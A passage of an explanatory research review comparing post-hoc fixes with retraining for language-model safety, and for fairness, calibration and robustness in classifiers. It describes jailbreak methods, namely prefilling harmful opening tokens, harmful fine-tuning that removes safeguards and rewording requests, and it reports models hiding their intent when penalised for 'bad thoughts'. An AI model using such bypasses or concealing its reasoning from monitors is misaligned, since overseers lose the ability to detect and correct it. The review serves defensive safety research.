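In the test of safety adapters, only the adapters had a classifier to switch them off. Without it, the same adapter reduced harmfulness by 45% and kept 91% of the MT-Bench score, which is clearly worse than fine-tuning. A fine-tuned adapter switched on only for suspicious requests might also have kept most of the model's usefulness. The safety test counts incoherent answers as harmless, and the small adapter writes poorly on its own, so part of the 93% may come from bad writing. A larger version, which copies and retrains the model's last two layers, reduced harmfulness by 83% with no visible loss on MT-Bench and added less than 8% to the computation.

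Arif and colleagues report that their prefix slows the model by 2.5%, compared with 24% for LoRA, a common type of adapter. The LoRA slowdown applies only while the adapter is kept separate from the model's weights. A developer can merge the adapter into the weights, which is why Krishna and colleagues count it as adding no overhead at run time, but it is then no longer easy to remove.

Prefixes also combine badly. When Arif and colleagues averaged a prefix against toxicity with one against gender bias, the model produced toxic text for every test prompt, as it had with no prefix. Placing the second prefix after the first left the toxic rate at 83%. The best method was to keep training a single prefix on the second problem while repeating examples of the first, but the toxic rate still rose from 43% to 58%. Prefixes are therefore only partly like software patches, since a developer can't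 fix ten problems by installing ten prefixes.

### Why internal edits are less portable than wrappers

A company that rents its model through an API can rarely edit the model's internals. It can't even use the learned prefix, because an API accepts words and the prefix consists of numbers that don't correspond to words. *A Data-Centric Approach for Safe and Secure Large Language Models* (2025) compares ProFS, which edits the model internally, with a small model that rewrites toxic text after the main model produces it. The paper reports that both reduced toxicity, but that only the rewriter can work without access to the main model.

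An edit made for one model also can't be reused in another, because the thousandth activation in Llama doesn't correspond to the thousandth in Qwen, and the two models may not even have the same number of activations. TRACE, for example, needs a new patch for every base model. A developer who replaces the model has to recompute every vector, projection and weight difference, but can keep a text filter after retesting it.

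Repeating the procedure on the new model may not work either. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), vectors meant to make models acknowledge hints in their written reasoning had an effect on Gemma 3 12B but not on Qwen 3.5 9B. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested three other steering methods on many models and found all three methods "extremely brittle across models and tasks".

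The settings also vary. Uppaal and colleagues removed two directions from GPT-2 but ten from each of the larger models. They started at layer 11 in some models and layer 15 in others. Stickland and colleagues had to cut the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.125 after fine-tuning the model for safety. A developer can find such settings only by trying them on the model being corrected and measuring both kinds of error each time.

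Some of the structure carries over between models. Lu and colleagues found that the main difference between characters, how much each resembles the usual assistant, was nearly the same in Gemma, Qwen and Llama. The third most important difference in Gemma was almost unrelated to the third in the other two. Training data transfers better than any direction does. Arif and colleagues used answers from a safe version of Aya 23, a multilingual model, to train prefixes for both Llama 2 and Llama 3, with similar gains in safety.

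## What does retraining change, and does the change last?

A developer who edits a model by formula chooses which weights or activations to change. In retraining, the developer supplies examples or scores, and the algorithm adjusts the weights in whatever way reduces the error fastest. The change can be much smaller than the developer intended.

### What developers train on

In supervised fine-tuning, people or other models write good answers to a set of requests, including refusals of harmful ones. Training then makes the model more likely to give these answers, by minimising

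−Σ log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is the request, y_t is the token at position t in the good answer, and π is the probability the model gives to that token after the request and the earlier tokens. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.1 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3. Training therefore changes the model most where it would have written something else.

Raters often find it easier to choose between two answers than to write a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses their choices in three steps:

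1. The model writes several answers to each request, and raters say which they prefer.
2. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences as a score r.
3. The main model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The third step maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log[π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where π_ref is the model as it was before this training. The second term is a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, and β sets its strength.

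DPO, the method that ProFS competed with, drops the reward model and trains directly on pairs of answers. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in 2023. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

−log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

At the start of training, both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of a refusal and halves that of a harmful answer, then with β = 1, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

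Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, so developers can also train them to reason over a written policy. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, a model first answers requests with the safety policy in its prompt, and a second model selects the examples that follow the policy best. The developers then remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the selected reasoning and answers, so it learns to recall the policy. They then train it further with reinforcement learning, using scores from a model that can read the policy. Unlike a user of gpt-oss-safeguard, a developer who wants to change the policy has to train the model again.

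Adversarial training adds an attacker. The developers search for inputs that make the model misbehave, train it to respond safely to them, and repeat. In latent adversarial training the attacker alters the activations instead of the text:

min over θ of [max over δ of L(θ, δ)]

The attacker looks for the small change δ to the activations that maximizes the loss L, and training adjusts the weights θ to reduce L despite that change. A related method, circuit breaking, trains adapters that leave the activations for harmless text unchanged but push those for harmful text toward a direction at right angles to the original, so that the model can't continue its usual processing.

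All of these methods start with a pretrained model. The remaining option, pretraining on filtered data, means training a new one.

### Safety in the first few words

In 2024 many researchers suspected that safety training changed models less than it seemed to. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changed the first few tokens of Llama 2's and Gemma's answers.

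The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so making the first token unlikely is enough to make the answer unlikely. Suppose a model starts a harmful answer with "Sure" 90% of the time and then completes it 50% of the time. Cutting the probability of "Sure" to 0.1% makes the full answer 900 times less likely. But anyone who can begin the model's answer with "Sure" still gets the rest 50% of the time.

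Llama 2 7B Chat, which is safety-trained, began its reply to 96.1% of 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when researchers forced its replies to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", because text that starts with a refusal usually continues as one. When they instead started the safety-trained model's reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and with 40 tokens in 57.0%.

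Qi and colleagues give two reasons why safety training mainly changes the first few words of a response. People who write example answers don't start to explain how to build a bomb and then refuse halfway. In RLHF, the reward model scores only responses written by the model being trained, and once that model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful openings that would be penalized.

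They therefore fine-tuned Llama 2 to refuse even after a harmful answer had begun. The training data contained 256 harmful requests, with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer inserted before the refusal half the time, and ordinary requests to preserve the model's other behaviour. After this training, the attack that supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer succeeded in 2.8% of cases, and the one that supplied 40 tokens succeeded in 4.5%. The model's win rate against an older model on ordinary requests fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

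Later methods affect tokens further into an answer without such artificial examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that trains in stages. Averaged over three models, the paper's measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0 between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer.

Even well into a harmful answer, a model's activations may still indicate that the answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and reading the activations there. Those activations separated harmful from harmless answers, and the separation became clearer as the answer grew longer. Activations at ordinary words gave a much weaker signal. The link between recognising harm and refusing is therefore shallower than the recognition itself.

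Safety training can also cover only a narrow range of wordings. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, rewrote harmful requests in 20 styles. Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1% of the original requests, but with 91.5% of those rewritten in the most effective style.

### A wrapper stored in the weights

Such a small change is easy to undo. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful questions and answers. The model gave harmful answers 1.5% of the time at the start, 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Its predictions for the first few tokens of an answer changed most, because it had given the harmful openings a very low probability, which produced the largest errors.

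Fine-tuning on harmless data can also erode safety, though less severely. Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 23.4% of the test requests after fine-tuning on summaries of conversations. The rate rose only to 3.3% after fine-tuning on school mathematics, and Gemma hardly changed on either task, so the erosion depends on both the model and the data.

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) found that fine-tuning rarely changed a model's underlying abilities. It usually added a small change on top of them, which they called a "wrapper". When a wrapper hid an ability, the model started using it again after a few more training steps on a task that needed it. They used artificial tasks whose steps they could define exactly, so they could check what a model could still do after fine-tuning.

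If safety training works the same way, much retraining resembles a wrapper stored in the weights. Its advantage over an external filter is that every copy of the model includes the protection. However, anyone who can fine-tune a copy can remove the protection, and a customer may do so by accident while training the model for a harmless task such as summarising meetings.

If fine-tuning can hide a dangerous ability without deleting it, later training may also hide safe behaviour without deleting it, so it might be possible to restore that behaviour.

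### Reasoning models that stop refusing

After initial safety training, developers now train many models to reason at length. Deliberative alignment relies on the expectation that a model will be safer if it thinks before answering, but ordinary reasoning training rewards solving the problem, whatever the problem is.

Latif and colleagues tested OLMo 3, a family of models whose developers released copies from each stage of training. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of one set of harmful requests. Supervised fine-tuning cut this to 3.0% in the ordinary branch and 8.9% in the reasoning branch. DPO then raised the rate in both branches, and after reinforcement learning the rates were 3.9% and 7.6%. A developer who tested only after supervised fine-tuning would have overestimated the safety of the finished ordinary model. The two branches used different data, so the gap between them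 can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

Qwen3 allows a cleaner comparison because it can answer with or without reasoning using the same weights. Turning on reasoning raised the rate of unsafe final answers at all four sizes tested, for example from 31.7% to 40.8% in the model with 1.7 billion weights. At the largest size, 8 billion, the increase from 18.3% to 20.0% was not statistically significant.

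Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, argue that reasoning training masks safe behaviour rather than erasing it. They studied general models that developers had trained further on long pieces of reasoning from DeepSeek's R1. Adding a few examples of refusals to the prompt cut harmful answers on one test from 29% to 1%, although accuracy in school mathematics also fell, from 88% to 77% in one model. They then disabled the parts of the network that mattered most for reasoning but not for safety, and the models again refused harmful requests. Disabling 20% of the network at random did not have this effect, so general damage doesn't explain the result.

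A model that can't reason is of little use, so their repair method, SafeReAct, uses the disabled copy only as a guide. It trains small adapters with two aims. On harmful requests, the activations should match those of the disabled copy when it also receives a reminder to be safe. On reasoning tasks, they should match those of the original model. The loss is

α[(1 − t/2T) L_align + (t/2T) L_retain],

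where t is the current step, T the total number and α a constant. Training starts with all the weight on safety and ends with the two aims weighted equally. It needs no written refusals and took 300 steps on a single chip.

On one 7-billion-weight model, SafeReAct cut harmful answers on JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 45% to 1%. A rival method that trained the model on more than 50,000 harmful requests with carefully reasoned safe answers reached 8%, and lowered mathematics accuracy from 92% to 71%. Li and colleagues had used JailbreakBench to choose their settings, which biases that result in their favour, but harmful answers also fell from 27% to 5% on a different test. False refusals rose by no more than two percentage points. The evidence that these models had kept some safe behaviour is therefore fairly good. But SafeReAct is a brief round of fine-tuning, and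 further training could presumably hide that behaviour again.

### Repair with 30 prompts

Latif and colleagues tried a repair that doesn't need gradients or knowledge of the model's internals. Their method, ESPG, makes 30 copies of the model with random noise added to the weights, scores each copy's answers, and moves the weights towards the noise that scored well. Each update is

θ_new = θ + αĝ − αλ(θ − θ_base),

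where ĝ is the direction estimated from the scores, and the last term pulls the weights back towards their starting values. During training, a system prompt reminds the model to refuse harmful requests, so that there are more good answers to learn from. The researchers remove this prompt for testing.

Training with ESPG on only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts lowered the unsafe rate of VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, from 15.4% to 9.9%. The general model that VibeThinker-3B came from had a similar rate, 10.5%. Without the pull towards the starting weights, the rate fell only to 13.8%, a drop that could be due to chance. The experiment covered one model and one training run. The same language model scored the training answers and judged the final test, and the researchers had checked earlier versions on the same test prompts. They didn't measure false refusals separately.

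ESPG's scoring penalises harmful text in the model's reasoning as well as in its answer. Training against a detector's signal can make the detector less informative. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising models for "bad thoughts" made them hide their intent and did not stop most of the misbehaviour.

### Protecting safety while the model learns something else

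A company that fine-tunes models for customers would rather prevent damage to a model's safety than repair it. The obvious method is to mix some of the original safety training examples into the customer's data, but few developers publish those examples.

Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, use a technique called generative replay to get substitutes from the model. They tell the model that it refused a request in one of 38 areas, such as theft or privacy, and ask it to repeat the request. They collect the model's answers to these requests, then remove duplicates and irrelevant requests. A safety classifier flags the unsafe answers, and the model writes refusals to replace them. The resulting examples make up 10% of each customer's training data. Preparing them takes about 13 minutes on one H100 chip, and the developer can reuse them for other tasks.

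Averaged over five harmless tasks, Llama 3 gave 6.28% harmful answers after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.58% with the added examples. Its rate before any of this training was 3.73%, so the method made the model safer than it was originally. Most of the gain came from the rewritten refusals. When the researchers mixed in the model's own answers without correcting them, the rate was still 5.91%. Llama 3 was also less safe when the share of added examples was 30% than when it was 10%. Fang and colleagues measured harmful answers and accuracy on the tasks, but not whether the models also began to refuse harmless requests.

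Qi and colleagues protect the opening tokens instead. Their method multiplies the usual training update for each token by

w_t = 2σ(β_t [log π_original(y_t) − log π_θ(y_t)])

The weight w_t starts at 1 and shrinks as a token becomes more likely than it was in the original model. With β_t = 2, the setting for the second to fifth tokens, a token that has become ten times as likely gets only 2% of the usual update. With β_t = 0.1, the setting from the sixth token on, it still gets 89%. The model can learn new content while its first words stay almost fixed. This works for a company that runs the training itself, but a person who has downloaded the weights can train with the ordinary formula instead.

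Other methods limit how much safety may decline on average. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, point out that an average can hide serious failures. Suppose that 90 of 100 safety prompts are unaffected by fine-tuning and the loss on the other ten rises by 2, which makes the safe answer about seven times less likely. The average rise is 0.2, which may look acceptable. They instead limit the share of prompts that get noticeably worse:

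(number of prompts with Δ > τ) / n ≤ α

Here Δ is the rise in loss on a prompt, τ is the largest rise they accept, and α is the share of prompts allowed to exceed τ. They set τ to 0.1, which corresponds to a fall of about 10% in the probability of the safe answer, and α to 5%. At each step, their method uses the ordinary update if it meets the limit, and otherwise changes the update only as much as needed to meet it.

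Gradient training can't use a count directly, because a count jumps from one whole number to the next. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace it with a smoother formula that is never smaller than the true share. With the settings in their main experiments, this formula equals ten times the average rise in loss, counting prompts that improved as zero. The method therefore still limits an average, but better answers to some prompts can't offset worse answers to others. The average rise must stay below 0.005, which ensures that loss rises by more than 0.1 on no more than 5% of prompts. Training estimates these quantities from small batches, so the limit can still be broken by chance.

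The table gives one result for each of the three methods. The tests and judges differ, so the rows can't be compared.

| Method | Model and training data | Harmful answers, ordinary fine-tuning → protected | Task score, ordinary → protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative replay | Llama 3 8B, school mathematics | 9.2% → 0.4% | 65.2% → 65.3% |
| Protected first tokens | Llama 2 7B Chat, conversation summaries | 23.4% → 3.2% | 51.7 → 50.1 |
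| Chance constraint | Qwen3.5 4B, half school mathematics and half harmful answers | 63.7% → 36.0% | 63.3% → 26.7% |

The chance constraint was tested under by far the hardest conditions, since half of its training data was harmful. It kept the model at about 35.0%, its level before this training, but accuracy in mathematics fell substantially. On two easier tasks, accuracy fell slightly or not at all. The method also preserves the model's initial level of safety, even when that level is poor. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 78.6% of the test prompts before the harmful fine-tuning, and to 78% to 79% after fine-tuning with the constraint. Each training step takes roughly twice as long as usual.

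### Leaving the knowledge out

None of these methods removes what the model learned in pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model is harder to corrupt if it never sees certain material. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on data without text about dangerous biology.

Their filter has two stages, like Anthropic's cascade. The first catches any document that contains at least two terms from a list, which a language model drew up from 24,453 documents about biology with possible military uses. In the second, a small classifier decides which of the caught documents to remove. More than 90% of documents never reach the classifier, so running it took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. For most of the training data, though, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed everything the list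 caught, about 8.4% of documents. That must have included much harmless biology, but they saw no loss on tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. Many were easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also ran a version that didn't show the choices together. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version.

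The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models, because the knowledge was missing from them rather than suppressed.

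Ten thousand steps is still not many, since the whole attack took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They think the attacker's main difficulty would be finding good data. The research dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous dataset would need rarer expertise.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. This reduced medical ability as much as removing documents did, with less harm to other abilities. Filtering may work better on larger models. In the largest ones they tested, it slowed learning about medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have. Timing also seems to matter,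 since Moonshot filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro's data only in the later stages and the model kept most of its skill at writing exploits.

A model that lacks knowledge can still use information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, and the filtered models did well on them when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A model connected to a search engine could therefore look up much of what its developers had left out, although a person could use the same search engine without the model. Adding circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from using the passages, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

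For a closed model, the same weakness can be useful. A provider could keep dangerous biology knowledge out of the weights and give vetted researchers access to a database of it, so that the model could help only them with it.

Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for attitudes. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data, and after safety training their models were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a precise fact comes from a few documents, so a filter can remove nearly all of them, while a model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without any special knowledge. A model may also need examples of such behaviour in its training data to recognise it. If they are right, filtering can keep a model from learning how to grow a virus, but developers still have to train it not to insult people.

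## What do direct comparisons of the two approaches show?

Researchers usually test wrappers and training methods on different models and data, so their published results can't simply be compared. Studies of classifiers offer closer comparisons because they evaluate post-hoc fixes and retraining on the same test. Post-hoc fixes tend to do well when the model's outputs already contain the information needed to correct them, and retraining tends to do better when they don't.

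### Fairness by moving a threshold

A classifier that predicts who will repay a loan gives each applicant a score, and the lender accepts everyone above a threshold. If the scores are less accurate for one ethnic group, the lender may turn away more of that group's reliable borrowers. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed correcting this after training by giving each group its own threshold. They defined two standards. Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve the same share of reliable borrowers in every group. Equalized odds also requires it to approve the same share of those who would default in every group.

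Suppose a lender earns 1 on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default, and each group has 100 applicants who would repay and 50 who would default.

| Group and threshold | Accepted who would repay | Accepted who would default | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 620 | 80 | 10 | 40 |
| A, 640 | 70 | 8 | 38 |
| B, 620 | 50 | 5 | 30 |
| B, 580 | 70 | 12 | 22 |

With a threshold of 620 for everyone, 80% of reliable borrowers in group A get loans but only 50% in group B, and the lender earns 70. Thresholds of 640 for A and 580 for B bring both groups to 70% and cut the profit to 60. This meets equal opportunity but not equalized odds, because 16% of defaulters in A get loans, compared with 24% in B. To meet equalized odds at these rates, the lender would have to decide some of A's cases at random, until its decisions about A were as inaccurate as those about B.

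Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to calculate how much of the highest possible profit a lender would keep under different fairness standards. They assumed that the lender makes money only if at least 82% of borrowers don't default. The lender would keep 99.3% with one threshold for all races, 92.8% under equal opportunity and 80.2% under equalized odds. It would keep 69.8% under demographic parity, an older standard that requires the same share of all applicants in each group to get loans.

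They also proved that retraining can't improve on the thresholds if the score is the best possible estimate of each applicant's chance of repaying, given everything the lender knows. In that case, an applicant's other details carry no information about repayment beyond the score. If a fair rule uses all of those details, replacing them with the details of a random person in the same group with the same score leaves the rule's error rates unchanged in every group. A rule that uses only the score and the group can therefore do as well as any other.

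For an imperfect score, the extra loss is at most

2√2 · d,

where d measures how far the score is from the ideal one. It is the largest difference between the two in the share of people above any threshold, checked separately for repayers and defaulters in each group. If d is 0.01, the extra loss is at most 0.028 on a scale where a mistake costs no more than 1. With a poor score the bound promises little. Hardt and colleagues therefore advise developers to look for better data first, and to adjust thresholds only when that is no longer an option.

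### Eleven thousand models

Over the next seven years, hundreds of papers reported improvements on group thresholds, usually by changing the training data or algorithm. Cruz and Hardt (2023) checked such claims in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* by training 11,000 models on six datasets, five of them from US census surveys. On each of those five, they combined four standard learning algorithms with five fairness methods and tried 50 settings of every combination.

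Cruz and Hardt found two flaws in the earlier comparisons. Researchers had usually required the thresholds to equalise error rates between groups exactly, while allowing the fairness-trained models some difference. They had also started from different base models, so a fairness method could do better just because its underlying scores were more accurate. Cruz and Hardt solved the second problem with "unprocessing", which means choosing group thresholds for each fairness-trained model purely for accuracy. This showed how good the model's scores were without the fairness constraint.

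They then picked the most accurate model on each dataset and adjusted its thresholds to reach every level of fairness. The adjusted model matched or beat all 1,000 models trained on that dataset, within the margin of error.

This is strong evidence for thresholds, but fairness methods may still be useful. On three of the five census datasets, the most accurate model had been built with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt conclude that the method helped by finding better scores. Some of the methods also had more computing time to find them, with one taking about ten times as long as ordinary training.

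*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still takes the older view that training for accuracy and fairness together typically gives the best trade-off. That could be true for other kinds of data, since Cruz and Hardt tested only tables of facts such as age and education. Standard algorithms probably come close to the ideal score on such tables. A model that reads images or text may be much further from it, and the theorem's guarantee would then be weaker.

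Thresholds also require the lender to know each applicant's group and be allowed to use it. When that isn't possible, *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) trains a second model to estimate the group from the applicant's other details. The correction then depends on that estimate as well as on the score.

### Recognising unfamiliar images

A classifier trained to tell animals apart should flag a picture of a car as unfamiliar. Post-hoc detectors measure how unfamiliar an input is using a finished classifier, for example from its highest probability or its activations. Training methods change how the classifier learns so that unfamiliar inputs are easier to detect. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) ran the same tests on about 40 methods of both kinds.

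Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 50%. The table gives the best result from each kind of method, excluding those that train on extra unfamiliar images. CIFAR-10 has ten categories of small photographs, and ImageNet-1K has 1,000 categories of larger ones.

| Classifier trained on | Unfamiliar images | Best post-hoc detector | Best training method |
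|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Similar to the familiar ones | 90.6% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Very different | 93.5% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet-1K | Similar to the familiar ones | 78.2% | 76.5% |
| ImageNet-1K | Very different | 95.7% | 92.2% |

Training did better on the small dataset, and post-hoc detection did better on the large one, ImageNet. The researchers suspect that the more complicated training methods need larger models or longer training. The ImageNet comparison was also uneven because three training methods took too much computing power to run, and where no official version of a method existed, the researchers only fine-tuned an already trained classifier. The result is therefore better evidence about what a developer can achieve with modest computing power than about the limits of training.

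No method was best on every test. ASH, which prunes and rescales a classifier's activations, was the best detector on ImageNet-1K. But on CIFAR-10 it scored only 78.5% on very different images, compared with 90.7% for the classifier's own highest probability. ASH also did much worse on a transformer, a newer design, than on the usual image network. RotPred, the training method that did best on similar images with CIFAR-10, scored 76.4% on the equivalent test with CIFAR-100, compared with 80.3% for the highest probability.

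Some methods train the classifier on examples of unfamiliar images, which gives it information that no post-hoc detector could extract from the original classifier. One of these methods, outlier exposure, scored 88.3% on unfamiliar images similar to those in CIFAR-100, compared with 81.1% for the best post-hoc detector, but its training examples resembled part of the test. On images very different from CIFAR-100, it scored 81.4%, slightly below the best post-hoc detector's 82.9%. Outlier exposure helps developers who can predict what kind of unfamiliar input the classifier will receive.

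Post-hoc detectors struggle with images of new subjects that resemble familiar ones, because the classifier may process both almost identically. *BootOOD* (2025) reports that post-hoc methods often stop improving in such cases. The detectors can also mistake a change of style for a change of subject, for example by flagging a blurred photograph of a dog as something new. When Zhang and colleagues added familiar objects in unfamiliar styles to the ImageNet-1K test, the performance of the detector that uses the classifier's highest probability fell from 76.0% to 60.8%.

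### Confidence that matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 80%. Modern neural networks are often overconfident. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues made popular in 2017, corrects this with a single number. It divides the model's scores z by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities:

softmax(z / T)

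If three categories have scores of 4, 2 and 0, the first gets a probability of 87%. Dividing the scores by T = 2 gives 2, 1 and 0, and the probability falls to 67%. The developer chooses the T that best fits a set of labelled cases kept out of training. The order of the categories stays the same, so the model gives the same answers as before.

Developers can also discourage overconfidence during training. Label smoothing, for example, trains the model to give the correct category a probability of perhaps 90% instead of 100%. In 2021 Wang, Feng and Zhang found that several such methods improved calibration on their own but made models harder to correct afterwards. When the researchers applied temperature scaling to all the models, the ordinary ones were often better calibrated than the specially trained ones.

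An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model that sorts cases into two categories is right on 95% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones. After ordinary training, it assigns its answers probabilities of 99% and 90% respectively, so it is overconfident by 4 and 10 points. A temperature of about 1.56 lowers these probabilities to about 95% and 80%, which match its accuracy.

Now suppose that training against overconfidence brings the two probabilities closer together, to 88% and 86%. The model is then 7 points too cautious on easy cases and 6 points too confident on hard ones, so its average error is slightly smaller than the ordinary model's. But temperature scaling moves both probabilities in the same direction, so it can't correct both. The ordinary model was overconfident, but its outputs still separated easy cases from hard ones, which temperature scaling requires.

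Training can also make a post-hoc method more effective. LogitNorm fixes the overall size of the model's scores during training, so the model can't lower its error simply by making every score larger. *RankOOD* (2025) credits it with making unfamiliar inputs much easier to separate afterwards. In the OpenOOD tests on CIFAR-10, LogitNorm had an AUROC of 92.3% for detecting unfamiliar images that resemble the training data, compared with 88.0% when using the highest probability from an ordinary classifier. On ImageNet-1K, it did slightly worse than the ordinary classifier.

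### Resisting adversarial noise

Adversarial training can make a classifier resistant to adversarial noise. Randomised smoothing is meant to do this without changing the classifier. It makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and returns the classifier's most common answer.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 how much protection this gives. If the most common answer wins a share p of all noisy copies, no change to the image smaller than

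R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the size of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that leaves a share p of a bell curve below it. R measures the straight-line distance between two images, with each pixel value as a coordinate. In practice the developer can only estimate p, so they use a cautious lower limit on it.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius R is 0.64. With p = 0.55 it falls to 0.06, and at 0.5 or below there is no certified radius. An ordinary classifier is trained on few heavily noisy images, so its predictions on them vary and p is low. A developer can raise p by training the classifier on noisy images or by putting a denoiser in front of it. Smoothing is post-hoc, but its usefulness depends on either the classifier or the denoiser having learned to handle noise.

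Smoothing provides a proof of robustness, which adversarial training does not, but it requires running the classifier on a great many copies of each image. Adversarial training needs only one run per image, though it may fail against kinds of attack that weren't used in training.

Vaishnavi and colleagues compared adversarial training with their cleaner, which removes adversarial noise. One cleaner protected three classifiers on CIFAR-10, while adversarial training required retraining each one. The attacker knew about the cleaner and designed the noise to get past both the cleaner and the classifier.

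| Classifier | Accuracy under attack, adversarial training | Accuracy under attack, cleaner | Accuracy on normal images, adversarial training | Accuracy on normal images, cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 45.9% | 45.3% | 81.5% | 80.1% |
| VGG-19 | 39.7% | 42.9% | 72.0% | 78.2% |
| Small network | 36.4% | 45.2% | 69.5% | 79.6% |

The two methods were about equal on the strongest classifier, and the cleaner did better on the weaker ones, probably because it is a sizeable network and gave them capacity that adversarial training could not. The cleaner had also trained with these three classifiers, and it didn't protect others. With either method, all three classifiers were wrong on more than half of the attacked images.

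### Choosing an answer or training for it

Developers can use a reward model's scores to train a language model, as in RLHF. They can also leave the language model unchanged, have it write n answers to each request, and deliver the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n.

Best-of-n changes the system's answers by a limited amount. The usual measure of that change is the average of log(π_new / π_original), the same quantity that the β penalty holds down in RLHF. To calculate it, rank every answer the model might give by its score and let u be an answer's position on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. The highest of n answers falls at u with density nuⁿ⁻¹, so the shift is

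∫₀¹ nuⁿ⁻¹ log(nuⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives an upper limit, because the shift can be smaller if some answers tie. The limit is 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 4.55 for n = 256. The shift grows slowly, while the compute needed to generate answers grows in proportion to n. With n = 16, the model generates 16 answers every time and 15 are discarded. Training takes a lot of compute once, but afterwards the model needs to generate only one answer.

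Best-of-n is also limited to answers that the model already writes. If a model responds safely to a request 20% of the time, 16 attempts will include at least one safe answer with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%. If it responds safely 0.1% of the time, that probability is 1.6%. Reinforcement learning also starts from the model's own answers, but each update makes the good ones more common, so a rare answer can become the usual one after many updates.

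Best-of-n can outperform reinforcement learning when the model already gives good answers fairly often. In 2021 OpenAI tried both methods with the same reward model on WebGPT, which answered questions by searching the web. Raters preferred the best of 64 answers, as scored by the reward model, to the answers of the model trained by reinforcement learning. Using both methods together brought little further benefit.

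Neither method can correct a flawed reward model. In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised answers against one reward model and scored them with a second, more trusted one. As they pushed the first model's score higher, by either method, the second model's score rose and then fell, because more and more of the answers were ones that the first model scored too highly. Reinforcement learning moved the language model much further from its original behaviour for the same gain.

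Unlike best-of-n, a guard model doesn't need the main model to write a good answer, because it can replace every bad one with a refusal. Anthropic's classifiers prevented far more harmful answers than safety training did, but the test prompts were written to defeat that training. Steering, which relies on a direction that already exists in the model's activations, did worse against jailbreaks than safety fine-tuning.

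### When two fixes help or hinder each other

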